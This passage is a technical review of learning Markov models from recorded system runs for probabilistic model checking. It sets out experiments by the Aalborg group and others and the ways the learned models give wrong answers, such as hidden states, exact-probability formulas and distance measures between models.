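Both methods badly overestimated the chance that a player can keep the game going. On the larger machine, the highest achievable probability of lasting at least nine steps is 0.5, because the player has to press "stop" at some point and be lucky. At both 40,000 and 320,000 symbols, every tree and learned model gave a value above 0.9.

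A likely cause is the search for the best scheduler. If the recordings contain ten different situations in which someone pressed "stop" exactly twice, there is a 94% chance that the game continued both times in at least one of them. The model then gives "stop" no chance of ending the game there, and the scheduler that maximises the length of the game will steer it towards that situation. Merging states should reduce this problem by pooling data, but if the learner merges two states that show the same reels in different rounds, the model may allow the player to spin forever.

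Properties about prizes had much smaller errors, although the formulas looked just as simple. Mao and colleagues conclude that neither the size of the model nor the complexity of the formula predicts how accurate an answer will be. All the estimates moved closer to the true values as the data grew, but at very different speeds. An engineer who doesn't know the true model would have trouble telling which answers are still far off.

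### The workstation cluster

The 2016 paper also tests systems with time delays, using a computer network with two groups of workstations. Each group has a switch, and a backbone connects the two. Workstations run for two hours on average before failing, switches for five and the backbone for ten, and repairs take one, two and four hours respectively. The main question was how soon the service falls below a required level, for example when the number of workstations running and connected is less than three quarters of the size of one group.

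Mao and colleagues also generated more than 600 random timed formulas for each network size and averaged the absolute error over them. The table gives the results for 40,000 symbols. The baseline is a crude model with one state per symbol and equal probabilities for all moves.

| Workstations per group | True states | Learned states | Error, learned model | Error, raw tree | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
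| 4 | 200 | 213 | 0.015 | 0.037 | 0.424 |
| 8 | 648 | 578 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 968 | 794 | 0.053 | 0.164 | 0.293 |

For the largest network, the learned model's error was two thirds lower than the raw tree's, and the model took 16 seconds to learn. The tree's estimates became worse as the formulas extended further into the future. This is expected because most branches soon contain only a single run, and the tree has no information about what happens after that run ends. A statistical model checker that could run simulations of the network as long as each formula required would not have this problem, so the comparison shows the advantage of learning only when the recordings are short and fixed.

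An average over random formulas is also hard to interpret. Jaeger and colleagues note that the average depends on how often each formula is drawn, and that it is meaningful in practice only if those frequencies match how often users would check each formula.

### Equal data or equal time

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, gave learning and statistical model checking the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, whereas Larsen's group had given them the same recordings. They tested the group's 2011 algorithm, a genetic algorithm of their own and PRISM's statistical model checker on standard benchmarks and random Markov chains. Statistical model checking was significantly more accurate than either learner. Learning worked well for small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but some answers for larger ones were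 far off. In some cases, the error rose and fell as more data was added, which makes it hard to know when to stop collecting it.

Wang and colleagues also found a case in which smoothing made the estimates less accurate. In a leader election protocol, the true probability of success within a given number of rounds rises in jumps. The learned models gave a smooth curve, which was clearly wrong for three, four and five rounds, while statistical model checking followed the jumps.

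Learning also did not help with rare events in the test of a data-transmission protocol. The recordings contained no run with such an event, and the learned models gave it a probability of 0. Smoothing can estimate the probability of a rare combination of steps that appear in the data, but it cannot add a step or symbol that never appears there.

Learning compares better on computing time when there are many properties to check. On the smaller 2016 slot machine, learning took about a minute per million symbols, which Mao and colleagues estimate is of the same order as a single run of statistical model checking. Checking all 61 properties then took a few seconds on the learned model and several hours on the largest trees. They warn that the time for the trees overstates the difference, because PRISM is not designed for such trees and proper statistical model checking would be much faster.

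## How the answers go wrong, and later repairs

Most of the errors in the group's experiments shrink as the recordings grow. Some remain however much data an engineer collects, because the recordings omit something important or because the question requires an exact value that an estimate will almost never match.

### Symbols that hide a state

The learner assumes that the inputs and symbols seen so far determine the state of the system. In their 2012 paper, Mao and colleagues also tried a slot machine that breaks this assumption. The second reel has two kinds of bar that look identical. If the first kind is showing, the first reel stops at a bar with probability 0.30 and the third reel with probability 0.05. The second kind swaps these probabilities.

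With four spins, the true model of this machine has 510 states. IOAlergia learned a model with 437, the same number as for the machine with only one kind of bar. The maximum and minimum probabilities of each prize were still close to the true ones, and so were the highest expected winnings. The learned model became less reliable for choosing which reel to spin next, though it usually still beat a random choice.

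The learned models did much worse on questions about particular positions. The table gives the maximum probability of completing three bars on the next spin when two reels already show bars. The learned values come from four versions of the machine, with four to ten spins.

| Reels 1, 2 and 3 | True model | Learned models |
|---|---|---|
| bar, bar, not spun | 0.30 | 0.033 to 0.071 |
| bar, not spun, bar | 0.04 | 0.055 to 0.093 |
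| not spun, bar, bar | 0.30 | 0.084 to 0.094 |

The true value of 0.30 applies when the second reel shows the favourable kind of bar. An observer cannot see which kind it is, so the recordings give only an average. If the first reel shows a bar and the player then spins the second and gets another, the second bar is the unfavourable kind nine times out of ten, so the chance of a third bar is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.075. If the player spins the second reel before the first, the chance is 0.086. Even with unlimited data, a model that treats the two kinds as one would give about 0.08, close to the values in the last row. That is a fair estimate for a player who cannot tell the bars apart, but if three bars stood for an accident, an engineer relying on the model would underestimate the worst case by a factor of more than three.

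Some of the errors must have a cause other than the hidden symbol, such as too few recorded games reaching a position. Most of the learned values in the first row are below 0.05, which is lower than the probability for either kind of bar. In the middle row, the player has not yet spun the second reel, so nothing is hidden.

Mao and colleagues had already proved a partial guarantee for systems without inputs in 2011. If the true model is a Markov chain but not a deterministic one, the learned probabilities still converge to the true ones for every time-bounded property, such as "a failure occurs within 100 steps". They note that statistical model checking offers a similar guarantee. The theorem does not cover properties such as "a failure eventually occurs". The theorem applies to the coarse recordings of craps, which hide the value of the point. A model learned from 40,960 symbols of these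 recordings was off by an average of 0.005 over 1,102 random formulas, compared with 0.489 for a crude baseline model.

Engineers can create hidden states when they simplify a recording. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Learning probabilistic models for model checking*, an extended version of their 2016 comparison, give the example of a contract-signing protocol with dozens of integer variables. Learning from all of them would have taken days. They recorded only whether two statements from the properties were true, which reduced the learning time to seconds. In one configuration, the protocol is unfair to party A with probability 0.516 and to party B with probability 0.484. The learned model gave 0.496 and 0.504, which are close to the true values but make B appear to be the disadvantaged party instead of A. In two other protocols, leaving out the wrong variables gave every property without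 a time limit a probability of 1. Wang and colleagues regard the choice of what to leave out as an open problem.

Another approach is to learn models that can have hidden states. The Baum–Welch algorithm starts with a fixed number of states and a first guess at the probabilities. It estimates how likely the system was to be in each state at each moment of the recordings, recalculates the probabilities from these estimates, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. Bacci, Larsen and others apply it to MDPs in *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021). They note that IOAlergia can only approximate a non-deterministic system with a deterministic model, which often needs more states.

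Their comparison with IOAlergia used a deterministic robot-style grid world, which IOAlergia could have learned with enough data. But the ten-state model it learned fitted the training data less well than the Baum–Welch model and could not generate some of the observations. IOAlergia's advantage is that its running time grows only linearly with the amount of data. Because the grid world had no hidden states, the comparison does not show how well Baum–Welch would handle something like the two kinds of bar.

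### Questions about exact probabilities

Unlike an LTL formula, a formula in a branching-time logic such as PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) can itself contain a statement about probability, such as "after the next step, the chance of eventually seeing *a* is exactly 0.5". Mao and colleagues showed in 2011 that their convergence result does not extend to such formulas.

Their counterexample has four states. The start state always leads to a second state, which leads with equal probability to a third or a fourth, and the system stays in whichever it reaches. The fourth state is labelled *a* and the others *b*. The formula is true of this chain, but in a learned model the estimated probability might be 0.4996, which would make the formula false.

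More data makes this worse, because the estimate gets closer to 0.5 but becomes less likely to equal it. If 1,000 recorded runs pass through the second state, the chance that exactly half of them go each way is about 2.5%. With a million runs, it is less than 0.1%.

Mao and colleagues suggest either banning exact equalities from the logic or counting a formula as true if it is approximately satisfied. Banning equalities is not enough if the true probability lies exactly on a threshold. In the example, "at least 0.5" is also true of the system, but with a large data set it would be false in the learned model about half the time.

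### How much data is enough

The convergence theorem for LTL applies to each property separately, and no amount of data is enough for all properties at once.

The group illustrates this with a fair coin and a slightly biased learned model. Suppose the model gives heads a probability of 0.51, and the property is that at least 20,200 of the first 40,000 tosses (50.5%) are heads. A fair coin gives 20,000 heads on average with a standard deviation of 100, so the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean and the true probability is about 0.02. Under the model, the mean is 20,400 heads, so the threshold is two standard deviations below it and the probability is about 0.98. LTL can express this property by listing every sequence of 40,000 tosses with enough heads.

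A bias of 0.01 is a typical error for a model learned from 2,500 tosses, so the property covers 16 times as many tosses as the recording. With 100 times as much data, the typical bias falls to 0.001, but the same problem appears for a property that covers four million tosses.

An engineer with limited data would like a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee that, with a given number of recordings, the error stays below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. Statistical model checking can provide one for a single time-bounded property. By Hoeffding's bound, about 18,500 independent runs are enough to estimate the property's probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the system. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) addresses such guarantees for systems with inputs. The Aalborg group has none for its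 learned models. To state one for a whole model, the group would first need a way to measure how far the learned model is from the true one.

### Measuring the distance between models

In their 2014 paper, Jaeger and colleagues set out two demands on such a measure:

- *Parameter continuity.* If the learned transition probabilities approach the true ones, and the same moves are possible in both models, the distance must fall to zero.
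- *Property continuity.* A small distance must guarantee a small error. For every property and every tolerance, there must be some distance below which the error stays within the tolerance.

Each demand is easy to meet alone. A distance that is always zero satisfies the first, and one that puts any two different models as far apart as possible satisfies the second. Satisfying both is difficult, and most standard distances fail one or the other.

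| Distance | Parameter continuity | Property continuity for LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimilarity distance | no | yes |
| Bisimilarity distance, later differences discounted | yes | only for time-bounded properties |
| Kullback–Leibler distance over whole runs | no | yes |
| Kullback–Leibler distance per symbol | yes | no |
| Average error over all LTL formulas | yes | yes |

The bisimilarity distance extends Larsen and Skou's notion of equivalent states to states that are only similar. The distance between a fair coin and a biased one is 1, the maximum, however small the bias, so a learner can improve its estimate without reducing the distance. Fatmi and colleagues returned to the continuity of this distance in 2026, and their warning about merging states with imprecisely known probabilities concerns the same kind of jump in distance.

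Discounting removes the jump by giving less weight to later differences. But suppose a system shows *a* for a long time and then either shows *b* or never does. If two models disagree about the chance of *b*, their answers to "eventually *b*" differ by the same amount however long the delay, while the discounted distance between the models shrinks towards zero as the delay grows.

Jaeger and colleagues proved that this conflict is partly unavoidable. No distance can have parameter continuity and also guarantee, with a single threshold, a small error on all time-bounded properties. The coin example shows why. Under parameter continuity, a coin is within any given distance of a fair one if its bias is small enough. Yet however small the bias is, the answers for the two coins are almost opposite for some number of tosses. So no threshold on the distance can rule out a large error.

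The last distance in the table gives every LTL formula a weight and takes the weighted average of the errors. It avoids the impossibility result because its threshold may depend on the property. For example, if a formula has a weight of one in a million, the distance must be below one in a hundred million to guarantee an error below 0.01. In practice, one can only estimate this distance by sampling formulas, as the group did in the craps experiment.

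### Choosing the size of the model

In its 2011 and 2012 papers, the group controlled how much the learner merges by using a golden section search to find the best BIC score. This search is reliable only if the score rises to a single peak and then falls. Wang and colleagues plotted the score for several systems and found that it often went up and down repeatedly, so the search could miss the best value. With the method for single recordings, a badly chosen search range often gave an empty model.

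They replaced the search with a genetic algorithm that uses the same score. Each candidate assigns every node of the prefix tree to a state. The algorithm combines candidates, alters them at random, and keeps those that score well. It begins with one state per symbol and adds states one at a time until the best score stops improving.

Given the same computing time, this method was more accurate than the group's 2011 algorithm on most test systems. It also produced much smaller models. On the largest data set from Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication, its model had 101 states, compared with 16,190 for the 2011 algorithm. For random chains with eight states, it produced models with eight states at every data size, while the 2011 algorithm's models had between 21 and 181. The comparison did not include IOAlergia or systems with inputs.

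An engineer who already knows a system's states and possible moves can avoid wrong merges by learning only the probabilities. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) is a recent paper on learning parameters for verification.

### Recordings that nobody can repeat

Statistical model checking needs many runs, so its better accuracy doesn't help when a system cannot be restarted. Wang and colleagues tested two such cases with the Aalborg method for single recordings and their own genetic version, and both methods produced the same models.

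One case was a set of simulated gene networks, in which every gene is either on or off. The researchers compared the learned and true long-run probabilities of each state and judged the models "reasonably precise" because the mean squared errors were tiny. With five genes and 50,000 recorded steps, the typical error was about 2% of the average state's probability. But with ten genes and 20,000 steps, the typical error was 0.0002, about a fifth of the average probability of roughly 0.001 across the 1,024 states.

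The other case was a real water treatment plant, the Secure Water Testbed. Wang and colleagues modelled three of its roughly 50 sensors and tested the models on 7,000 readings from a different day. On average, the models gave each actual reading a probability of at least 0.97. But the readings change slowly, and each model predicts the next one from the current one alone, so a forecast that nothing will change might do almost as well. The researchers report no comparison with such a forecast. The test also did not check the probability of any safety property.

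### Choosing the inputs

When a system is available for experiments, the learner can avoid collecting most of its data from states that are already well sampled. Chen and Thomas D. Nielsen adapted IOAlergia in 2012 to guide the choice of inputs, aiming to learn an accurate model from less data.

Tappler, Aichernig, Larsen and colleagues adapted Angluin's query-based method to MDPs in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2019). They first assume an ideal teacher like Angluin's, but one that answers questions about probabilities. The learner gives a history of inputs and outputs followed by a new input, and the teacher returns the exact probabilities of the next output. In their example of a faulty coffee machine, the answer after a coin and a button press is coffee with probability 0.8 and a reset with probability 0.2. If the learner proposes a wrong model,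 the teacher returns a sequence for which the model and the system give different output probabilities.

The learner uses much the same criterion as the Aalborg group to determine which histories lead to the same state. With an ideal teacher, it learns the smallest correct model.

The practical version of the algorithm estimates the teacher's answers by running tests, which it can direct towards parts of the system it has not covered well. Tappler and colleagues prove that the learned model converges to the smallest correct one, and in their experiments it was more accurate than IOAlergia's with about the same amount of data. The guarantee again holds only in the limit, and engineers cannot use the method if they have only old logs.
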